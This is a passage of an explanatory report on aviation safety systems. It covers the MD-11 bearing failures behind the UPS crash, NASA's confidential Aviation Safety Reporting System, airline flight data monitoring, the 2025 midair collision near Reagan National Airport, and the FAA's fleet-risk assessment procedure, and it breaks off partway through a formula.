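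Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin in 1980 that classed a failure of the bearing race as a safety-of-flight condition. The bulletin predated the MD-11 but covered an aircraft with similar mounts. Boeing no longer has complete records of its decisions, so it is hard to establish why it reached the opposite conclusion. The missing records include its analysis of the first failure, in 2002.

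The mistaken judgement also affected later decisions. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines postpone the first special inspection of 104 structural parts, including the lugs. The limit for the lugs was 19,900 flights, and Boeing proposed 29,260. It supported the request with a calculation of fatigue life, although mechanics had found a cracked lug at 6,058 flights. The FAA approved the request. UPS's aircraft crashed after 21,043 flights, 1,143 flights after the inspection would have been due under the old limit. An inspection at that point could have prevented the crash if the lugs had already begun to crack.

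Incomplete reporting made the bearing look safer than it was, but I think misjudging the seriousness of the problem was the bigger failure. Boeing had seven of the ten reports, including the two most informative, and even ten reports in two decades would have fallen far below the frequency that Knaup described. A clear statement to the FAA and the airlines that a broken bearing could damage the lugs might have changed the outcome. David Springer, UPS's senior director of engineering, said Boeing's letters had made the problem sound "almost benign".

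UPS may have relied on them too heavily. The airline had a broken race on one of its own aircraft within nine months of the first letter, and it knew its inspections were less frequent than Boeing's. Springer acknowledged that nothing in the maintenance programme would have required replacing the bearing before it broke. "It would have flown to failure," he said. Guzzetti thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and ST Engineering all share some responsibility.

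### The grounding and the replies

UPS grounded its MD-11s on 7 November 2025 on Boeing's recommendation. The next day the FAA issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-23-51, which barred every MD-11 under its authority from flying until the operator had inspected it and corrected any faults using an FAA-approved method. On 14 November the agency replaced it with Emergency Directive 2025-23-53, which added the DC-10 family because of its similar design. Inspectors later found a displaced race on a DC-10 too.

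FedEx began flying its MD-11s again on 10 May 2026, after the FAA approved Boeing's plan for more frequent inspections and regular replacement of the bearing. Airlines must now replace it every 4,000 flights, about two-thirds of the flight count at the earliest known failure. UPS retired all of its MD-11s.

Boeing staff conceded at the hearing that the company should have classed the bearing as a principal structural element when the MD-11 was certified, according to STAT Times. Regulators use that term for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. The original analysis put the lugs in this category but not the bearing. Scott Hirsch, Boeing's senior director of fleet operations, said he could not explain why his predecessors had sent only some of the failures for safety review. He said all of them would be reportable today. Boeing has told the NTSB that it changed its safety process.

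The FAA replied, in part, that the rules for handling repeated failures are already stricter. Under the agreement as it stood in 2007, Boeing could attach a new failure to an old case, as it did with the UPS aircraft, so two failures counted as one case. Today each would be a separate case, and several similar cases could prompt the FAA to start its own review. That should make a pattern easier to notice, but it would not by itself have corrected the belief, which the FAA shared, that the second lug would hold.

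A year after the crash, the NTSB was still investigating and had not yet determined a probable cause, Rhoden reports in *A year after UPS plane crash, South End business owners struggle*.

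## Confidential reports by pilots, controllers and mechanics

A broken bearing leaves evidence that a mechanic can find, but when a pilot misunderstands an instruction and still lands safely, often only the crew know, and they may have good reason to keep quiet. Since 1976 the United States has invited pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report such events confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs on behalf of the FAA. A crash that followed a near miss on the same approach led to the system's creation.

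### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and a TWA Boeing 727 diverted to Dulles. The controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 when it was at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said, and the first officer started down to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

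The crew's approach chart had two views. The top view gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet until the aircraft passed a point called Round Hill. The side view covered only the last six miles and gave 1,800 feet. On the way down, the captain noticed the higher figure but decided it didn't apply, because the controller had cleared the flight for the approach without setting an altitude limit. The controller expected the crew to follow the chart. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew's decision to descend caused the crash, but unclear procedures had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was keeping the aircraft clear of the ground.

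About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, landed safely, and realised their error when they reviewed the chart.

United had started an anonymous reporting programme that January, and the crew used it. The airline spoke to the Dulles tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, but it sent its own crews a notice, which TWA's crews did not get. The notice warned that after the words "cleared for the approach", pilots were generally responsible for keeping to a safe altitude themselves, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

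Witnesses told the NTSB that people had kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA also had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report dangerous flight procedures around airports. But TWA and the US Air Force had both told the agency that pilots could misread the phrase, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor. A national reporting system might have brought United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it could not have forced the FAA to rewrite its procedures.

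In response to the crash, the FAA required every airliner to carry a ground proximity warning system by December 1975 and told controllers to include altitude limits in clearances of this kind.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, through a programme it launched in spring 1975. It promised on the reporting form to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. But a pilot who filled in the form was admitting a mistake to the agency that could suspend his certificate, the American equivalent of a licence.

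That August the FAA agreed to let NASA receive and analyse the reports instead, expecting that people would report more if the FAA could not find out who they were. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it did not enforce flying rules or investigate airline accidents. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

The FAA still provides the money and the protection from penalties, while NASA handles the reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. A committee from across the aviation community advises NASA. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the system's success to that committee, whose members helped develop the programme from the beginning.

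### From form to warning

A reporter can fill in a form online or on paper. An airline can also forward a copy of a report an employee made to its own programme. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can separate from the account of what happened.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. It leaves the names in these reports.

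Analysts group the remaining reports by event, so a captain's and a controller's accounts of the same incident become one record. They then choose which records to study in detail. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear something up. NASA later stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, so it no longer has the reporter's name.

The analyst also removes other identifying details and codes the event under standard, searchable headings. After a colleague checks the coding, NASA adds the record to a public database and destroys the original report.

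If an analyst spots a hazard, ASRS can send an alert to whoever can correct it. Analysts can raise an alert at any point from the first reading to the telephone call, without waiting for the coding, according to slides by NASA (2013). ASRS sends alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for the rest. NASA discusses some of these hazards with the FAA in a monthly conference call.

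One notice in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be corrected by 5 October. As at Dulles in 1974, pilots and controllers had different information, but this time a report exposed the problem without a crash.

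Many ASRS alerts concern airports, charts and air traffic control. Of 1,556 alerts between 2014 and 2023, 357 concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines. ASRS therefore covers many hazards that a mechanic's defect report would not, but it also picks up aircraft faults. In 2020, for example, the alerts included brakes that locked on take-off (NASA, 2021).

Pilots at other airlines can learn of an incident through *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that has printed extracts from reports since 1979. United's 1974 notice reached only United's crews, but today *CALLBACK* could publish the same story for everyone without naming the airline.

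### What the reporter gets in return

An FAA regulation and an FAA policy protect reporters in different ways. The regulation, 14 CFR 91.25 (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*), bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a criminal offence.

The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from radar or an inspector. Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), deals with that case. The agency can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a certificate suspension if all of these conditions hold:

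- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

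The last condition used to be harder to meet. A pilot might hear of a problem only when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, when the 10 days had already passed. According to AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, many FAA officials made allowances for this. The previous version of the circular made the allowance official.

The circular sets no limit on how many reports a person can file. But the finding of a violation stands even when the penalty is waived, so a pilot who avoids a penalty once would not qualify again for an event in the following five years. The protection is also weaker for deliberate acts. The FAA can't use the pilot's own report as evidence, but it can impose the full penalty if it learns of the act from another source.

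Most air traffic controllers come under a separate agreement, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, instead of these waiver conditions. The circular is guidance without the force of law, so the waiver is less firmly established than the ban on using reports.

### Fifty years of reports

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. In its first three months, it issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, about one for every 11, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The early reports may have contained more hazards that nobody had pointed out before, while many later ones describe familiar mistakes.

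The mix of reporters has changed too, as a comparison with a month's figures from NASA (1996) shows.

| Reporters | March 1996 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (2026 figure includes air taxis) | 1,815 | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 637 | 1,418 |
| Controllers | 83 | 266 |
| Flight attendants | counted under "other" | 1,302 |
| Mechanics | counted under "other" | 260 |
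| Dispatchers | not listed | 233 |
| Military and other | 33 | 672 |
| Total | 2,568 | 8,846 |

Pilots filed 95 percent of the reports in the 1996 month and 69 percent in the 2026 month. Mechanics still file only about 3 percent, so ASRS covers flight operations much more fully than maintenance.

According to NASA, the reports helped bring about several changes. Around 1979 they contributed to crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to share information and challenge one another's mistakes. They also contributed to the early work on systems that warn pilots of approaching aircraft, and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. More recently they led airlines to rename the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to make clear that this pilot has a job to do.

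This account comes from the programme itself and does not separate the effect of the reports from the work of everyone else involved. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The effect of a single alert is easier to check. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it nearer the runway edge. Statistical studies of whether airlines learn from near misses provide a broader test.

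Other countries and industries have copied the idea. Britain started a confidential aviation programme in 1982, NASA runs one for US railways, and researchers have proposed equivalents for AI. Such systems need continued funding and support. According to a handbook chapter, *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a European network for sharing confidential aviation reports began in 1992 and closed in 1999 because parts of the industry would not back it.

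### Airline programmes and just culture

Many US airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), usually a separate one for each profession. A committee with one representative each from the FAA, the employer and the union or other staff body reviews every report. If the members agree to accept a report, the FAA will generally take no action against the reporter, and the committee usually works out how to correct the problem, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If they reject it, the reporter may face enforcement.

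ASRS keeps the reporter's identity from the FAA, whereas ASAP gives the FAA a seat on the committee that reviews reports. Airline employees therefore have to trust that committee more than they have to trust NASA, which runs ASRS. But under ASAP, people who can change the airline's training or procedures hear about the problem directly, and they can ask the reporter more questions because they keep the reporter's name.

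If reports went only to an airline's own programme, the airline could repeat United's mistake of keeping a warning inside the company. Airlines now reduce that risk by sending copies to ASRS. According to NASA, 59 airlines had 149 programmes in September 2010, including 58 for pilots and 37 for mechanics, and 142 of the 149 had a secure electronic link to ASRS.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which supports ASAP programmes among smaller operators, also publishes anonymous cases. In one case from its *ASAP Case Studies for November 2025* (2025), a crew read back a descent clearance that was probably meant for another aircraft, and the controller did not correct them. The next controller asked whether anyone had cleared them to that altitude. The lesson for other crews was that a controller's silence does not confirm a clearance, which is close to what the TWA crew needed to know.

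European Union law calls its version of the bargain "just culture". Regulation 376/2014, which makes many reports compulsory, defines this as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers must not penalise staff for what they report. Member states must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only from a report, though this does not override national criminal law. The protection also does not apply to anyone who has shown serious disregard for an obvious risk.

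Because of the word "only", the EU rule against proceedings doesn't cover a violation that the authorities also learned of from another source, while the FAA's waiver can still help a pilot in that case. But the EU rule comes with protection from employers, which the FAA's circular doesn't include.

### What the reports cannot show

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and on what share of them people choose to report. ASRS cannot measure that share. Its yearly intake fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic reduced flying. Intake can also rise without any increase in danger, for example when another airline connects its ASAP programme to ASRS.

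The charter foundation faced the same difficulty in 2025, when monthly reports to its ASAP programmes fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. Flying might have become safer, the decline might have been seasonal, or employees might have reported a smaller share of problems. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought the last explanation more likely because ASRS was still receiving plenty of reports. An aviation reference entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people have often wrongly treated ASRS data as statistically valid.

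But one truthful report is enough to show that a hazard exists. Correcting the Gipper charts, for example, did not require knowing how often the problem occurred. An analyst who needs to know how often a hazard occurs should use data from every flight, including those on which nobody noticed anything wrong.

Near misses may also have different causes from other unsafe events. Safety specialists have long pictured accidents as the tip of an iceberg, with many minor events underneath that share the same causes. A researcher named Wright tested part of this idea on 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways. Technical faults made up 21 percent of the causes of near misses but only 1 percent of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver carrying out a brake test incorrectly. Organisational and management problems made up 30 percent of the causes of near misses and 54 percent of the causes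 of unsafe acts. The sample was small and the comparison did not include accidents, so it does not refute the iceberg idea, but it suggests that a fall in one kind of minor event is weak evidence of a fall in the others. United's near miss was still useful because it exposed the exact misunderstanding that later killed 92 people.

NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. A reporter can misremember, or leave out an embarrassing detail. Telephoning the reporter or finding a second account of the same event helps, but once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can contact the reporter with new questions. The main check is the investigation by an organisation that receives an alert. After one notice about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. This works for alerts,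 but researchers who download thousands of records get no such check.

Some pilots file mainly to protect themselves, drawn by the prospect of what AVweb's *ASRS* calls a "get-out-of-jail free card". Their reports can still be true, and if the waiver produces an honest account of a hazard that would otherwise have stayed secret, the FAA gains more than it gives up. But the waiver probably skews reports towards mistakes that might bring a penalty, such as flying at the wrong altitude. A more serious gap is that it excludes deliberate acts, so a pilot who knowingly breaks a rule under pressure from management has less reason to report it. Wright's railway data suggest that such acts can be especially revealing about how a company is run.

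Reports can also lead to superficial fixes. One pilot told ASRS that he had landed with the wheels up because his noise-cancelling headset blocked out the warning horn, and suggested taking one earpiece off before landing. Another pilot complained to Britain's equivalent programme that crews who wore headsets over only one ear were struggling to hear each other. Taking off an earpiece might help the first pilot, but everyone else would still have a headset that can block out a warning. A lasting fix would have to come from whoever designs or approves the equipment.

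ASRS cannot order anyone to make that fix. Some of this weakness is necessary to get the reports at all, because people would have more reason to be careful about what they told NASA if it could ground aircraft or punish airlines. The FAA and other recipients replied to 108 of the first 130 alerts. But a reply may only explain why nothing will change, and the FAA had already heard from TWA and the Air Force before Flight 514 took off.

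## Flight data monitoring

Flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from ordinary flights, picks up problems that nobody aboard noticed and shows how often they occur.

Even good data can go unused. Government computers had recorded thousands of close encounters between airliners and helicopters at a Washington-area airport before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near it on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people.

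### From the recorder to the crew

Many airliners carry a quick-access recorder as well as the armoured one that investigators recover after a crash. The quick-access recorder stores hundreds of parameters, such as speed, height, engine power and control positions. Mechanics collect the data on a memory card, or the aircraft transmits it after landing.

Software divides each flight into phases and compares the recorded readings with limits that the airline has set for each phase. A reading outside its limit is called an exceedance, and the software usually grades it by severity. An analyst checks the serious ones, because a faulty sensor or a wrong runway height in the software can produce an exceedance on a normal flight.

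The data may show that a crew descended too fast without showing why. In many programmes, only one trusted person, often a pilot from the union, can match a flight to its crew. This gatekeeper calls the pilots, asks what happened, and passes their explanation to the analysts without naming them.

### Counting unstable approaches

Pilots land most safely when they have settled the aircraft's speed and path well before touchdown. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit group, publishes limits that many airlines adapt. By 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, an aircraft should meet all of these conditions:

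- Its speed is no lower than the reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots above it.
- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute.
- The landing gear is down and the flaps are in the landing position.
- Engine power suits the approach.
- It is on the correct path and needs only small changes of heading and pitch to stay there.

An approach that fails any of these tests is unstable, and the crew should abandon it and climb away.

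Suppose an airliner with a reference speed of 135 knots passes 1,000 feet in cloud at 162 knots, descending at 1,300 feet per minute. The software flags both the speed and the descent rate. If the crew continues and touches down at 150 knots, the aircraft has 23 percent more kinetic energy than it would at 135, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. It might then run off the end of a short, wet runway.

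The gatekeeper might learn from the crew that a controller asked them to keep their speed up and then turned them towards the runway late. The airline can then check whether this happens to other crews. If one in eight approaches to that runway is unstable, compared with one in thirty elsewhere, the airline would do better to talk to air traffic control than to retrain the two pilots.

Unstable approaches are useful to count because they are precursors, which are events that can lead to a rare accident but are more frequent and less serious. Suppose an airline makes 300,000 landings a year, 3 percent of them from unstable approaches, and one landing in two million ends in a serious runway overrun. The airline would have 9,000 unstable approaches a year but only one overrun every six or seven years. If better training cut unstable approaches by a tenth, the yearly count would fall by 900,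 about seven times the difference between two years typically produced by chance. Even if the training halved the rate of overruns, the airline would need decades of accident records to be sure.

The link between the two is a simple product:

expected accidents = flights × share of flights with the precursor × chance that the precursor leads to an accident

If every overrun in the example followed an unstable approach, the chance of an unstable approach ending in an overrun would be one in 60,000. The airline can measure its share of unstable approaches within months, but it has almost no data on how often they end in overruns. Reducing unstable approaches reduces overruns proportionally only if the remaining unstable approaches are no more dangerous than before. Crews who know the limits might slow down just enough to pass the check at 1,000 feet, and the recorded rate of unstable approaches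 would then fall more than the risk of an overrun.

### Flights that break no limit

Preset limits catch only problems that somebody anticipated. Researchers at NASA, MIT and elsewhere have developed methods that instead look for flights unlike the others.

One method samples the same parameters from every flight at fixed points before touchdown. Fifty parameters at 90 points give 4,500 numbers for each flight. The software puts these numbers on a common scale, compresses them, and measures how much the flights differ from each other. Normal flights form clusters, perhaps one for each common way of flying the approach, and the software flags any flight that lies far from all of them. It can detect an unusual combination of speed, power and flap setting even if each reading is within its own limit.

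An analyst still has to decide whether a flagged flight was dangerous, since a rare wind or an unfamiliar airport also makes a flight unusual. A missed hazard is harder to catch than a false alarm. If crews do something hazardous every day, the software learns to classify it as normal and doesn't flag it.

### Why pilots accepted it

Recordings of every lapse could easily be used for discipline. Section 13.401 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA adopted in 2001, partly prevents this. The FAA can't use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline gives the FAA summary data without identifying details. A separate set of rules, Part 193, lets the FAA protect such information from public disclosure.

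Warren Randolph, acting head of the NTSB's aviation safety office, said organisations needed such protection before they would share data, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). But the regulation restrains only the FAA. Pilots also need protection from their employer, usually through an agreement between the airline and the union. The agreement's main safeguard is the gatekeeper.

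Since 2005, ICAO has required airlines to run flight data monitoring programmes for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg. Under its standard, the programmes must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data. The United States leaves participation voluntary and calls its version Flight Operational Quality Assurance.

### Pooling data across airlines

A single airline may see too few cases of a problem to recognise it. In 2007 the FAA and the industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine their data. It draws on 104 sources, including flight recordings, crews' voluntary reports, defect reports and accident records, according to the National Academies. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, runs ASIAS for the FAA. MITRE removes identifying details, looks for trends, and gives members dashboards that let an airline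 compare itself with the others. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

In 2022 the National Academies, citing a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the FAA had no robust way to decide which requests for analysis to handle first, and some answers took months. The FAA's safety inspectors had no access to national trends, and the agency didn't expect to have full predictive tools until 2025.

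ASIAS also lacks worldwide operational data, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to protect a whole fleet.

Members may also have to wait for routine data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet in the Washington collision, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear on the dashboards.

### The collision near Washington

Helicopters near Reagan National Airport used to follow Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33 descended across it. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern shoreline would be about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, according to Military Times' *Safety board calls to end helo flights* (2025). The gap was even smaller further west, over the water.

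Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a helicopter's pilots say they can see an airliner and take responsibility for avoiding it. On the night of the collision, the crew of an Army Black Hawk twice told the tower they had the traffic in sight. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) told Congress that the crew had missed the word "circling" in a message about the jet's approach to runway 33, and part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport.

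Investigators then went through the records of earlier encounters. The counts depend on how close an encounter has to be to be included and on which system recorded it.

| Event near the airport | Period | Count | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
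| Less than 600 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | same | 210 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | same | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | FAA |
| Airliner's collision-avoidance system told the crew to manoeuvre because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | airlines, ASIAS |
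| Pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters, through airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | airlines, ASIAS, FAA in part |

The 15,214 encounters occurred over 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport, a rate of about 1.6 percent. Most were probably not near misses, because the threshold is wide. The radar data also doesn't show whether a helicopter's crew could see the airliner and had agreed to avoid it. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are much more likely to have been near misses.

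Even so, Reagan National looked safer than average on one common measure, how often airliners' collision-avoidance systems tell crews to climb or descend. When another aircraft gets too close, the system first warns the crew to look for traffic, then gives the instruction if the danger grows. The NTSB found that between February 2020 and February 2025, crews near the airport received such instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally.

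But the system suppresses these instructions below 900 feet on descent, to avoid false alarms near the ground. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk from helicopters near bridges farther from the runways, but they could not use this measure to see what happened closer in. Below 900 feet, the system still gives the earlier warnings to look for traffic, but about half the airliners using the airport didn't save them for flight data monitoring. The jet's crew received a warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to manoeuvre.

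### Why nobody acted

The FAA's air traffic organisation had the fullest set of data. One of its systems, which automatically flags risky encounters, produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. According to Homendy, the reviewers used their own judgement and looked mainly at whether people had followed the rules. A helicopter crew that had properly accepted visual separation could therefore pass very close to an airliner without the reviewers seeing a problem.

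The FAA's other radar-based system also contained evidence that helicopters often flew too high. On the northern part of Route 4, 260 of 523 flights over 13 months rose above the ceiling at least once. The FAA had not used the system to track such flights before the crash.

The Army knew even less because it monitored Black Hawk flight data only for maintenance. Defense Department policy required a safety programme, but an Army official testified that the Secretary of Defense's office had declined to pay for one. The Army's near-miss records for October 2019 to February 2025 contained 24 events, none of them near Reagan National.

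Other helicopter operators often didn't know they had triggered an alert. If a helicopter has no collision-avoidance system of its own, its pilot may never learn that an airliner's crew had to manoeuvre. The FAA had no established process for telling the people involved. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

PSA had a flight data programme and belonged to ASIAS, but it couldn't see the FAA's radar-based data. PSA required pilots to report instructions to manoeuvre, but not the earlier warnings, so a conflict below 900 feet could go unreported. Neither its own data nor the ASIAS dashboards led the airline to review the risk on runway 33.

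Better access would have helped PSA and the Army, but controllers at the airport had already identified the hazard. The tower had created a helicopter working group after an earlier incident in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The group proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. Senior FAA managers didn't adopt the idea, and the group's members recalled getting no explanation from them.

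The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of each helicopter chart. Such a review could have revealed the 75-foot gap without flight data, but the agency could not produce a record of any for Washington.

The controllers therefore lacked authority more than information. They understood the danger but could not move the route. The managers who could move it had no threshold at which they were required to act and no duty to answer the working group. Knowing the exact rate of close encounters would have strengthened the controllers' case, but the same managers might still have rejected it.

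The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, its failure to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation as probable causes. It also lists the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the airplane, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. The lack of effective data sharing was a contributing factor.

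The Army's review gave more weight to the last few minutes. Its author called the two broken radio transmissions "the most salient contributing factor", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026). Those transmissions may explain why this crew hit this jet. But even with clearer radios, the route would have stayed the same, and the next crew would still have had to spot an airliner at night with almost no room for error.

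### The FAA's response

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the crash. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB called for a permanent ban on helicopters using the dangerous part of Route 4 while airliners were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the recommendation the same day, according to Texas Public Radio's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025). Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, which the NTSB judged went further than its recommendation.

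The agency also cut the hourly limit on arrivals from 36 to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff. In May 2026 it said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports and now required controllers to keep them apart by radar, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

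Duffy also said the FAA was using artificial intelligence to search its data for hazards. That could help find encounters nobody has noticed, but the controllers' proposals didn't depend on a better search. The FAA has since analysed close encounters at airports with charted helicopter routes, but the published analysis left out Reagan National. In January 2026 the NTSB was still waiting to see a separate study that the FAA said it had completed there.

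In its final report, the NTSB made 50 recommendations, several of them about data. It recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of close encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also recommended that the Army start monitoring its helicopters' flight data. A common definition matters because early and later estimates of close encounters near Washington conflicted, as Jana Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

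In July 2026 Homendy said "we are no closer today" to closing many of the serious safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). One disputed remedy is a receiver that displays the positions other aircraft broadcast. The FAA declined to expand its requirements in 2024 but has since backed wider use of the receivers. In an NTSB simulation, a receiver would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision if the helicopter had been broadcasting. The House and Senate passed different safety bills, and in November lawmakers were still negotiating whether to require the receivers.

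A National Academies review commissioned by Congress and published on 18 November 2026 made 25 recommendations, including that Congress require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing more flights. The review found that the Army's risk assessment for the accident flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to find new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked. The committee's chair, James Bagian, said the weaknesses in managing risk existed "both prior to and since the accident".

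## Deciding whether one event endangers a fleet

When a part fails on one aircraft, the FAA's engineers have to judge the risk to every other aircraft of the same design. They follow a procedure called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data and, for airliners, use a calculation called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before the agency introduced TARAM in 2011, they relied mainly on engineering judgement, according to its draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*.

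In December 2018 a TARAM analysis estimated that a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX would cause about 15 fatal accidents if nobody corrected it. The FAA let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a fix, and another 737 MAX crashed three months later.

### From a report to a review board

Manufacturers, airlines and investigators supply the reports. Engineers set aside those that involve no hazard and make a preliminary assessment of the rest with whatever information they have. The FAA prefers a group to do this, so that the decision doesn't depend on one person, and the group must include a senior engineer from the field concerned. Its questions include:

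- Is there an unsafe condition so urgent that the FAA must act at once?
- Could someone have caused the event by interfering with the aircraft's software or networks?
- Does an existing airworthiness directive already deal with the hazard?
- Could the hazard affect other designs?
- Is the risk negligible?

An urgent case goes straight to an emergency meeting. Otherwise, an engineer estimates how likely each harmful outcome is and how many people it would kill. The engineer can ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 100 billion.

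If the estimated risk is more than two-thirds of the guideline for mandatory action, the case must go to a Corrective Action Review Board. Any proposal for a directive must also go to the board, however low the calculated risk. Someone who did not do the analysis has to check it before the board meets.

The board includes at least three engineers besides the one presenting the case, along with specialists in flight testing, operation, maintenance and production. If the members can't agree, the manager of the certification branch decides. The board may choose to do nothing about a risk above the guideline, but the manager must then sign a memo accepting that risk.

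Some hazards have an obvious cause and remedy. Engineers must do a structured analysis of the causes if the event is high-profile, involves software or several systems, or has an unclear cause, or if an earlier fix failed. The board can also ask for one.

The manufacturer usually proposes the remedy, and if it can't or won't, the FAA must develop one. Options include inspections, new parts, software updates, operating limits and grounding the aircraft. Engineers often combine a quick partial measure with a slower complete one. For each option, they calculate how much risk would build up between the day the board found the condition unsafe and the day airlines finished the work. Even if the calculated risk would be acceptable over two years, the work should not take longer than necessary.

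Afterwards, engineers watch for repeats of the old failure and for any new hazard that the fix has introduced.

### Fleet risk and individual risk

Fleet risk is the harm to expect from all the affected aircraft together over a stated period:

fleet risk = expected occurrences × P(unsafe outcome | occurrence) × severity

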